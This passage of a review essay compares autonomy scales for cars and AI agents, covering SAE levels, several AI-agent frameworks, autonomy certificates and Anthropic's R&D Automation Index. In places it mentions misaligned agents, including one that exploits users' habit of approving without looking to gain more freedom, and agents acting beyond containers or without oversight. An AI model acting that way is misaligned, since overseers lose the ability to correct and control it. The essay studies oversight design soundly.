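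He also claimed that the levels played a small part in the deaths of Tesla drivers, who may have thought they had "almost a robocar". This claim is harder to accept than his point about engineering, which has better evidence. He offered no evidence that any of those drivers knew the levels, and he acknowledged that carmakers deserved much of the blame. The drivers' manuals also included plain instructions to keep watching. Partly at his urging, SAE added a statement to its second edition that the numbers don't imply an order, but he thought this was not enough.

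Suppliers such as ZF and Mobileye have advertised "Level 2+" systems, which usually let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and Chinese carmakers have gone as far as "L2.9". SAE doesn't allow fractional levels, so both labels are invalid. The plus sign does reflect a real difference, since a system that changes lanes by itself on a motorway is much more capable than one that only follows the lane markings. But it wrongly suggests that the driver's duty has also shrunk. Drivers stop watching more easily when a system rarely needs help, so a system labelled "L2.9" may need the most careful supervision.

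Popular summaries, including Kommersant's, have made this worse by describing Levels 2, 3 and 4 as "hands off", "eyes off" and "mind off". J3016 doesn't mention hands in its definition of Level 2, and many Level 2 systems require the driver's hands on the wheel. "Hands off" describes what some Level 2 systems permit but omits the requirement that the driver constantly supervise the system.

Researchers who study cooperation between drivers and cars also object that J3016 records only whether a system steers continuously. Some cars let the driver and the system steer at once. The system pushes the wheel gently towards the centre of the lane, and the driver can feel the push and overrule it without switching anything off. In other cars, the system steers alone until the driver disconnects it. J3016 cannot distinguish the two, although the driver's experience is very different.

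Using Sheridan's ten levels for cars is unlikely to help, because they have no level for sharing control either. Some researchers have proposed them because they describe more kinds of interaction, but Kim and colleagues note that others found the list confusing to interpret and apply.

### Three modes, four categories or two kinds of car

Most of the proposed alternatives have fewer categories and describe them by what the person is responsible for. Euro NCAP, which tests new cars for European consumers, and BASt adopted three driving modes. BASt, whose work became the basis of the SAE levels, published its version in 2021 and now recommends this simpler scheme for the public.

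| Mode | Who is responsible for driving | Matching SAE levels |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted | The driver, at all times | 1 and 2 |
| Automated | The vehicle, until it asks the driver to take over | 3 |
| Autonomous | The vehicle, with no need for a driver | 4 and 5 |

The three modes show drivers whether they have to watch the road, which is what matters most to them. They give buyers less information than the SAE levels about what a system can do, since the first mode covers both basic cruise control and a system that changes lanes by itself. The names are also easy to confuse, and few people outside the field would guess that they may sleep in "autonomous" mode but not in "automated" mode.

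Philip Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed four categories: assistive, supervised, autonomous and vehicle testing. Unlike the European modes, his categories separate a car that helps a driver from one that drives while a person supervises. The testing category covers people like Uber's operator, who supervise an unfinished system on public roads. Koopman treats this as a distinct job that needs a trained person, whatever level the developer hopes to reach.

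Templeton preferred to separate driver assistance entirely from what he called robocars, and to sort robocars by whether they can drive on motorways, faster city streets or slower ones. This would have prevented the term "Level 2+", because an assistance system could not move into the other group however much it improved. It would also leave out Level 3, as he intended.

Better names may not be enough. In 2019, Bobbie Seppelt and colleagues tested alternatives to SAE's wording and found that people understood "assistive driving" better than "driver assistance", but they found no best name for Levels 2, 3 or 4.

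Kim and colleagues suggest two layers of description. Experts would describe a feature's abilities, its operational design domain and the person's duties separately, while the public would see only a few modes, such as manual, assisted, supervised and unsupervised. They compare this with biology, where most people use a general name for small cats and specialists use the exact species. The evidence is modest, coming mainly from a three-hour workshop with seven European experts, who had to imagine what ordinary drivers need, and from a selection of manuals and advertisements. One author works at BASt, which promotes the three modes. Kim and colleagues concede that designing a clearly better scale is hard.

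### A vocabulary for experts

Defenders of J3016 reply that critics expect too much of it. They say it defines terms for specialists, imposes no requirements and doesn't rate safety, and that it wasn't written for the consumers who misread it. Kim and colleagues accept much of this, and describe experts as the intended audience. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), a report SAE published for the standard's tenth anniversary, goes further and credits J3016 with giving engineers a common language. It also describes how later editions added the human roles, fleet operations and remote assistance that earlier ones had neglected.

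SAE's own conduct weakens the defence that it writes only for experts. Its guiding principles for J3016 include usefulness in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse". It also released a chart meant to simplify the levels "for consumers", according to its *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019). Heavy Duty Trucking explained that the chart used two colours to separate the features that need human supervision from those that don't. That was a sensible change, and close to what Templeton had asked for.

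Experts don't always agree on the terms either. Kim and colleagues give lane-keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, but SAE excludes it from the scale because it acts only momentarily. They apparently mean what SAE calls lane centring, which steers continuously. Car buyers, who know the taxonomy less well, are unlikely to tell the two terms apart.

The defence is strongest for regulation. Kim and colleagues observed that policymakers use the levels to start discussions, then switch to specific features and requirements when they write rules. China did this in 2026, when it issued one mandatory standard for Level 2 and another for Levels 3 and 4. The second standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. ABC Color reports that it requires systems to be as safe as a qualified human driver and requires manufacturers to test them in simulation, on tracks and on roads. According to City News Service,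 carmakers had often escaped blame for crashes by pointing out that the driver was supposed to be watching, but they will now bear some legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4.

The level determines which of these standards applies, and the standards set the safety requirements. This is a reasonable use of a scale that doesn't measure safety, as long as regulators check the maker's choice of level. Otherwise, a company could avoid the stricter rules by calling its system Level 2 and making its customers responsible for supervising it.

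## Levels of AGI and the autonomy levels for AI agents that followed

The SAE driving levels gave AI researchers a model to copy. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind hoped that their framework would help people compare AI models, assess risks and measure progress "in an analogous way to the levels of autonomous driving". They credited the driving levels with making clear discussions of policy and progress possible, though many car buyers misread those levels. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The researchers reviewed nine definitions of AGI and decided to describe steps toward it instead of a single endpoint.

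### Six ways of working with an AI

Morris and colleagues' framework has two scales. One grades an AI's performance against people who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" AI does as well as or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. An AI can reach any of these levels in a narrow task or across most mental tasks. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, because it was competent at short essays and simple programming but not at most other tasks.

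The other scale grades autonomy, by which they mean the way a person and an AI work together.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Performance likely to make it work | New risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None | None |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and hands minor parts to the AI | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skill, disruption of industries |
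| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarizing documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Excessive trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program that analyses the games | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | One-sided emotional attachment to an AI, rapid social change |
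| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does subtasks | Advancing science, as in protein folding | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistants that act alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. "Levels of AGI" uses "Expert" for a level on both its performance scale and its autonomy scale, so an AI with Expert performance may be used only as a tool.

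### Unlocking a level without having to use it

Morris and colleagues wrote that growing capability "unlocks" new ways of working but does not determine which one people choose. In their example, cars that can drive themselves anywhere are widely available, but people might still drive by hand to teach a beginner, to take a licence test, for fun, or because bad weather stops the sensors from working. Similarly, a school could let pupils debate with a capable model at Autonomy Level 3, check their grammar with it at Level 1, and ban it from exams.

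General systems make some autonomy levels possible at a lower performance rating than narrow systems do. A general model rated only Emerging overall may be Competent or even Expert at a few tasks, and people can rely on it for those. Morris and colleagues also expected the upper three autonomy levels to require abilities that ordinary skill tests miss, such as recognizing when to ask a person for help.

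The researchers estimated the entries in the fourth column. They did not test how good an AI must be before people can work with it as an equal, and they left the design of a benchmark to others. The word "unlock" can also mislead, because a company can already give a weak model full control of its customers' accounts. Morris and colleagues were estimating when a way of working would succeed and catch on, and their table can't show that somebody has adopted it too early.

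Some of the entries are also hard to reconcile with the definitions. A biologist who submits a protein's chemical sequence to a program and gets back a predicted shape is asking an AI to do a substantial piece of work, which fits the description of Level 2. Morris and colleagues used protein folding as an example of Level 4, perhaps because they gave more weight to the program's performance than to its independence. At Level 5 they assumed that a fully autonomous AI behaves as people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them, but misalignment is the first risk they listed for that level. It is unclear whether an AI that runs entirely alone and pursues the wrong goal belongs at Level 5 or on the scale at all.

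Morris and colleagues criticized Sheridan's scales and their successors for describing only how much control a designer gives up to the computer. That is true of the short version of the ten levels, but the 1978 table also had a column for the person. Morris and colleagues considered their approach compatible with Shneiderman's view that a system can have high automation and high human control at once. But their levels run along a single line from a person doing everything to an AI doing everything, so such a system has no obvious place on it.

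A September 2025 revision of "Levels of AGI" renamed the 99th-percentile level, previously "Virtuoso", and still described autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". By then other researchers had begun to classify AI agents that were already on sale.

### One research request at five levels

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They therefore named each level after the user's role. The user is whoever makes the initial request, and may be another AI. For example, a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialized agent is that agent's user.

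To explain the levels, Feng and colleagues imagined a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The agent can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. The model, tools and request are the same at every level, and only the way the agent deals with the user changes.

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans the project and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a browser, summarizes a report on request, and completes lines of code when the user starts to analyse data.
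- **Level 2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The user hands over the reading and summarizing but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall it reports the problem, and the user decides that it can skip the article. Both add findings to a shared document, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work, but it asks the user which topics to explore further and whether its references are reliable. If the user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis, the agent rewrites its plan. The user can comment, request changes or pause the agent, but can't take control of it.
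- **Level 4, approver.** Before the work starts, the user can specify which actions need approval. The agent shows its plan without asking for comments and chooses the datasets itself. It interrupts only when it needs a password or an access key, or wants the user to confirm that a casual report in bullet points will do.
- **Level 5, observer.** The agent does the research, analyses the data, writes the report and works around every obstacle. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off switch, but has no other control.

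When writing a report, a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while a Level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it.

Feng and colleagues suggested Level 1 for work that needs expertise and where mistakes have serious consequences. They suggested Level 2 for people who want to practise a skill, such as a language, while the agent handles less important tasks, and Level 4 for work with many small decisions that do little harm if they are wrong. As of June 2025, they placed Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, OpenAI's Operator at Level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at Level 3 and the programming agent Devin at Level 4. Their Level 5 examples were the research projects Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which produces research papers.

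Each level combines who plans, when the agent asks the user, and whether the user can take over, though designers could choose these separately. An agent might plan and finish the whole economic report alone but let the user rewrite any part of it at any time. Its independence suggests Level 4 or 5, but the user's ability to step in belongs to Level 2.

Approval also appears near both ends of the scale. A Level 1 agent needs the user's consent to carry out an action it proposes, and a Level 4 agent needs it before a consequential action, but the Level 4 agent does more between approvals. An approver may see the work for the first time when a question arrives, and then has to judge a dataset or a payment without knowing what led to it. This is the out-of-the-loop problem again, though Feng and colleagues cited none of the experiments on it. They did ask how designers could stop users from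 approving everything without looking, and how anyone would notice a misaligned agent that exploited this habit to gain more freedom.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argued that a developer can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and the environment it works in. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a limited agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They also distinguished autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it processes calculations all day without supervision.

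Separating autonomy from capability is useful for governing agents, because a developer who is worried about an agent can make it consult people more often instead of making the model less capable. Developers can nearly always make a capable agent ask more questions, but removing the approval screen won't enable a weak agent to write a sound economic report alone.

Morris and colleagues had said something similar when they wrote that greater capability makes new ways of working possible but doesn't determine which ones people use. Feng and colleagues counted them among those who suggested that powerful models are mainly useful at the higher levels of autonomy. This is a little unfair, since Morris and colleagues had expected people to want lower levels for some tasks however capable AI became. The two papers differ more in their requirements for the top level. Morris and colleagues expected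 full autonomy to require a model that performs like the best 1 percent of people, while Feng and colleagues require only that the user can't intervene except by switching the agent off. That is why Morris and colleagues say that nobody has reached the top level, while Feng and colleagues give two examples of it.

### Autonomy certificates

Because a developer chooses an agent's level, outsiders need a way to find out what the developer chose. Feng and colleagues proposed an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which tests AI models, or a company. The process would have four steps:

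1. The developer gives the issuer a private working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher.
2. The issuer runs its own tests.
3. If the agent behaves as described, the issuer grants the certificate, which other developers and other agents can read. If it doesn't, the developer has to revise the agent or the argument.
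4. The developer applies for a renewal whenever the agent or its environment changes, for instance when the agent gets a tool that can alter a database.

The maker decides a vehicle's SAE level. Outside certification would make it harder for an AI agent's developer to claim a convenient level. It could also help developers who combine agents, because agents that are all at Level 1 will all wait for instructions, while agents that are all at Level 5 may hardly communicate, which makes the group hard to steer or audit.

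Feng and colleagues also wanted certificates to improve the companies' safety rules, some of which depend on whether an AI can complete a dangerous task by itself. If a Level 5 agent can earn money unaided and a Level 4 agent needs a single approval to do the same, a yes-or-no test would classify only the first as dangerous, although the risks are similar. The example is sound, but it also shows a limit of certificates, because the issuer can certify that the agent will ask for approval but not that the user will think before giving it.

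Renewing certificates could be a heavy burden, because developers often change models, prompts and tools, and any such change could invalidate a certificate. Feng and colleagues suggested a quicker procedure for minor updates. Deciding which updates are minor would need some testing, since a small change to a prompt can alter when an agent stops to ask.

### Measuring autonomy by the help an agent needs

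Most tests of AI agents measure how many tasks an agent completes alone. Feng and colleagues proposed also measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI can help. The agent first tries the tasks without help. If it scores below a chosen threshold, the helper gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on down the levels until the agent reaches the threshold. The level at which it does so is the agent's autonomy level.

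Suppose an agent completes 55 percent of a test's tasks alone, 70 percent with approvals and 85 percent with advice. Its autonomy level depends on the completion rate required.

| Threshold | Least help that is enough | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | None | 5 |
| 65 percent | Approvals | 4 |
| 80 percent | Advice | 3 |

The agent is the same in every row, so two testers would have to agree on a threshold before comparing their ratings. The helper matters too, because an economist's advice would raise the score on the research task more than a novice's would.

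The test also partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to separate from autonomy. If the developer installs a better model that completes 82 percent of the tasks alone, the agent rises from Level 3 to Level 5 at the strictest threshold, although nobody has changed the rules for when it consults the user. The test does reflect design in the case of an agent that waits for approval before every action. That agent will stall in the first round, when nobody answers, so it can't be rated Level 5 however capable it is.

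The issuer of a Level 3 certificate would be guaranteeing that the agent will consult its user. The assisted evaluation shows only that some consultation was enough for the agent to succeed, so the issuer would also have to check that the agent still consults the user when it could finish the task alone.

### Two meanings of "consultant"

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, reproduces both scales. The scales share two level names but place them in opposite order.

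| Level | Role of the AI, for Morris and colleagues | Role of the user, for Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | Operator |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant |
| 4 | Expert | Approver |
| 5 | Agent | Observer |

The consultant on the 2023 scale is an AI that waits until a person calls on it, while on the 2025 scale it is a person whom the AI calls on as it runs the project. A manager who reads that a new system works "at consultant level" could therefore expect to do most of the work or very little of it. The level numbers are ambiguous too, since Morris and colleagues placed models that help write code at Level 2, while Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft Copilot, which does much the same for programmers, at Level 1.

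The word "agent" causes a similar problem. "Levels of AGI" (2023) uses it as the name of its top autonomy level, but all five levels of the 2025 scale describe agents. Lassiter and Bent point out that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

Researchers had not settled on one scale by 2026. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a risk classification for agents that companies build for their own use, adopted the five user roles and called for stricter controls at higher levels. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) used Mirsky's 2025 scale, which runs from L0 to L5. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks, and an L3 agent can also recognize when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. The researchers rated their agents at L2. The agents could send email, run commands and manage files, but couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners.

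An agent rates higher on Mirsky's scale if it knows when to ask for help, but lower on the scale of user roles if it needs to ask. Both rules make sense, since the first scale measures judgment and the second measures the user's involvement. But a developer who improves an agent by training it to stop and consult its owner at the right moment may raise its level on Mirsky's scale and lower it on the other.

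### Whether anyone should build the top level

All these scales end in full autonomy, which may suggest it as a goal, but *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues, argues against pursuing it. Their own levels rise as the user provides less input and as developers write less of the code that determines what the agent does. They saw risks increasing with each level and no benefits inherent in agency that would offset them.

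Feng and colleagues agreed that the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small uncorrected errors can build up over many steps. They saw two possible exceptions. One is an agent in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world. The other is an agent handling information so complex that a user who intervenes would introduce mistakes. The second exception is harder to defend, since a user who can't follow the work also can't tell when to press the off switch.

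Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rejected full autonomy as a goal unless developers fully contain what the system can affect, reliably align it with human intentions and significantly limit its capabilities. A system that met all three conditions would be much less useful than the assistants companies hope to sell. The disagreement is narrower than the title of Mitchell's paper suggests, because nobody in it defends an agent that acts freely in the world and that people cannot correct.

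### Four ratings instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave each agent four ratings. The rating for autonomy adapts the SAE levels:

- **A.0, none:** the system acts only as its principal, the person or group in charge, dictates.
- **A.1, restricted:** it automates a single task.
- **A.2, partial:** it automates a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take control at any time.
- **A.3, intermediate:** it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions.
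- **A.4, high:** it does all tasks alone in certain circumstances.
- **A.5, full:** it does all tasks without oversight or control.

Goal complexity runs from a single goal that the agent pursues directly to goals it generates for itself. Generality runs from one task, such as a board game, to everything people can do with their minds. Efficacy, the remaining rating, combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguished simulated, mediated and physical environments. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people.

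| What the agent can change | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it only observes | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| A little | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| A substantial amount | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Nearly everything | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

They then rated four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
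| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless taxi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can affect only a game, while Claude can operate a computer. A regulator who saw only the autonomy rating would treat them alike. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not combine their ratings into one score, which avoids the arbitrary weights that let an ALFUS evaluator rank either of two robots higher. They also expected a system's profile to change when a developer adds tools, memory or better reasoning to the same model.

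The framework's goal complexity corresponds roughly to ALFUS's mission axis, but its treatment of the environment is different and arguably better suited to judging risk. ALFUS measures how difficult the surroundings are for the robot, while efficacy measures how much harm or good the system could do in them.

Agents that act directly on real software systems are common, but they don't fit any of the environments well. If an agent deletes a company's customer database, the environment isn't simulated, because the database is real. It isn't mediated either, because the agent acted without a person in between, and a database isn't a tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ran into this problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they described as acting mainly in a mediated environment but able to affect the world more directly through other software. They presented the table as a starting point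 and suggested that later versions might also consider the speed, scale and reversibility of an agent's actions.

The autonomy levels are less precise than the SAE levels they come from. SAE assigns defined driving duties, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count tasks, and an agent's work has no standard list of tasks. For example, an agent might search for flights, compare prices and fill in the booking form, while the customer approves the payment. The agent does three of the four tasks, which is most of them, so it rates A.3. If the rater also counts choosing the destination, the dates and the budget, the agent does three of seven and may drop to A.2.

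They advised regulators to oversee more autonomous agents more closely, with periodic review for A.1 and continuous monitoring for A.4, together with a way to override the agent. But they also wrote that an agent becomes more autonomous only as people direct or oversee it less. If monitoring an A.4 agent lowers its rating, and the lower rating calls for less monitoring, the advice is circular. It works if ability and permission are kept separate, so that the rating describes what the agent could do unsupervised and the regulator decides how closely to supervise it.

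*Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) also objected that existing scales are based only on how people and AI divide responsibility. Its scale for laboratory research gives an agent a level in each of several areas, including reasoning, forming hypotheses and doing experiments, and the lowest of these is the agent's overall level. The ALFUS group had considered a similar rule.

### Reading an agent's autonomy from its code

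In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure autonomy without running the agent, because tests cost money and the agent may do damage during them. They inspected the orchestration code, the software that passes instructions to a model, gives it tools and controls what happens to its answers. Their examples used AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and they scored five attributes at three levels each.

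| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Only conversation | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Any code the model writes |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container, which separates the agent from the computer it runs on | Access to the internet and the computer itself |
| Orchestration | Developers fix the order of steps | Flexible, with a maximum number of rounds | No limit |
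| Human in the loop | Agent always consults the user | Agent consults the user about when to stop | Agent never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Much of the scoring consists of finding particular settings. For example, AutoGen's "human_input_mode" setting has three values (always, terminate and never) that match the three levels of human involvement. Three researchers scored ten applications and then agreed on a final score for each. They measured their initial agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

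| Attribute | Applications scored lower | Middle | Higher | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

Cihon and colleagues wrote that no application scored low on observability, but their table lists five that did. The sentence is probably a mistake, because they went on to explain that open-source developers tend to keep logs, which fits the table.

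Overall agreement between raters was substantial (kappa = 0.64), but it was much weaker for actions. Cihon and colleagues attributed this to custom tools and additional frameworks, which make it hard to see everything an agent can do. Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all cases fall into one category, as they did here. Still, actions are probably the most important attribute for safety. Ten applications are too few to show whether trained raters would agree more often.

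The scores also showed that developers mostly kept AutoGen's standard settings for human oversight. The developers of Composio, one of the ten applications, departed from a different default by repeatedly letting agents run code outside the protective container. If this pattern holds more widely, the people who write a framework can influence the autonomy of thousands of agents by choosing cautious defaults.

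Cihon and colleagues acknowledged that code inspection has limits. One agent in an application may consult the user while several others work without asking anybody. The researchers also could not say whether an agent that asks for approval once, after trying several search tools, is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click. They suggested that the answer might depend on the kind of action that needs approval. Code inspection also misses behaviour that appears only when the agent runs.

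Feng and colleagues accepted code inspection as an easy preliminary check, but objected that it doesn't capture how agents and users interact. The objection is strongest for agents that take instructions in ordinary language. A developer may write "ask before spending money" in the prompt, but whether the agent obeys depends on the model. For settings that the software enforces, the code is better evidence than a test. If a program always stops for approval, an inspector can see that in a few lines of code, while a tester who saw it stop in a hundred runs still couldn't be sure it would stop in the next one.

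## Autonomy levels in use: AI companies' ratings and risk rules

Most scales for AI agents describe what a developer could build or a user could allow. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used one to measure Claude's role in the company's AI research and development. It reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of that work, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure comes from the R&D Automation Index, a prototype that Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outsiders see how much AI systems contribute to building their successors.

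### How Anthropic rates its own research

Anthropic took its levels from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. O\*NET, the standard American database of occupations, describes research too broadly to track its automation, so Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of an AI laboratory into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems. It rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. The right-hand column applies the levels to an invented case, a training run that has gone wrong.

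| Level | Role of the AI | Finding out what went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | The researcher reads the logs alone |
| AL1 | Marginal | The AI explains an error message |
| AL2 | Assists | The AI plots the data, and the researcher works out the cause |
| AL3 | Collaborates | The AI tests explanations that the researcher chooses |
| AL4 | Leads | The researcher asks for the cause, and the AI finds it and proposes a repair for approval |
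| AL5 | Autonomous | The AI notices the problem, finds the cause and repairs it unasked |

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic applies the levels to research tasks, so the same model can be at AL4 for one task and AL2 for another. This avoids rating a whole machine with a single number, which caused trouble with drones. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the evidence came from Slack messages and other internal records. In August more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or higher, including at least 64 percent at AL3 itself. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

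Claude models did the rating. Anthropic acknowledged that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that companies have no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The boundary that matters most, between AL3 and AL4, is hard even for a neutral rater, who has to decide whether a researcher gave "close direction" or only supervised. A Slack message that credits Claude with finding a bug may leave out two hours of steering. Epoch AI called its own ratings "quite subjective". A rater that is equally generous every month would still get the direction of the trend right, and people could test for that consistency by scoring a sample of the same records. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

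### Why 26 percent is not a speed

The share of work rated at a given level changes only when a task crosses that level's boundary. Suppose research consists of four equal tasks, and a rater counts a task as led by Claude once Claude does 80 percent of it alone. In February Claude does 75, 70, 50 and 30 percent of the four tasks, so it leads none of them. If only the first task then rises to 85 percent, the share that Claude leads jumps from zero to 25 percent, although its total contribution grows by only 2.5 percentage points. If instead the last two tasks had risen to 75 percent, Claude's total contribution would have grown by 17.5 points, but the share it leads would still be zero.

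Anthropic's chart of the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads" starts in August 2025, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The share was still below 1 percent six months later, then rose to 26 percent over the next six months. The share alone doesn't show whether many tasks were already just below the threshold for "leads" or Claude became much better in those months.

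The 26 percent share also doesn't convert into time saved. If Claude did that work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74 percent of the old time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also speeds up the work at AL3, or lower, because some of the work Claude leads might never have happened without it. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made this last objection before the index existed, calling the fraction of work that AI does a nearly useless measure because AI changes what work a company does. A similar argument on the same blog was that even if AI writes 90 percent of the code, engineers may be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

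METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the speed directly by examining internal data and interviewing staff for 11 weeks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score that had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration, although the share of work at AL5 was still zero. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance and not from fully autonomous work, according to extracts Zvi Mowshowitz published in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

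Staff estimates were much higher. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Faster workers don't produce equally faster progress, partly because experiments still need computing time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making labour about five times as fast would double the overall pace of progress. On that estimate, a true twelvefold gain should have more than doubled the pace, so the staff may have been too optimistic. METR (2026) had already warned in May, in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

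In the same review, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI research could speed up before AI fully automated it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". After reading the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already, though a rule that applied only at AL5 would not have taken effect.

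Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a company report on where Anthropic stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His second reason is serious, but the redactions leave the public dependent on what each company chooses to release. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) had described the evidence on this subject as "patchy, voluntary releases".

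Benjamin Todd extended the index's trend to forecast that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. He noted that other methods gave similar dates. The index adds little evidence for those dates, because the tasks that remain below AL4 may be the hardest ones, and because AL5 requires people to stop approving the work, which is partly their decision.

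### Measuring hours instead of levels

METR's best-known measure rates models by time horizon instead of by level. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR hired programmers and timed them on its tasks, according to an April 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, making a program for testing share trades run faster on graphics chips, takes a programmer about eight hours. GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds, and GPT-5's was about three hours.

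The time horizon is measured in hours, which have equal steps and a true zero, so a rater doesn't have to decide where collaborating ends and leading begins. But its tasks limit what it can measure. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. It put Claude Mythos Preview only at "at least" 16 hours, about as far as it could measure without new tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Epoch AI noted that such tests leave out much of a researcher's job, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success. A model that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks is also far from one that a manager could leave alone for 12 hours. The time horizon also measures only capability.

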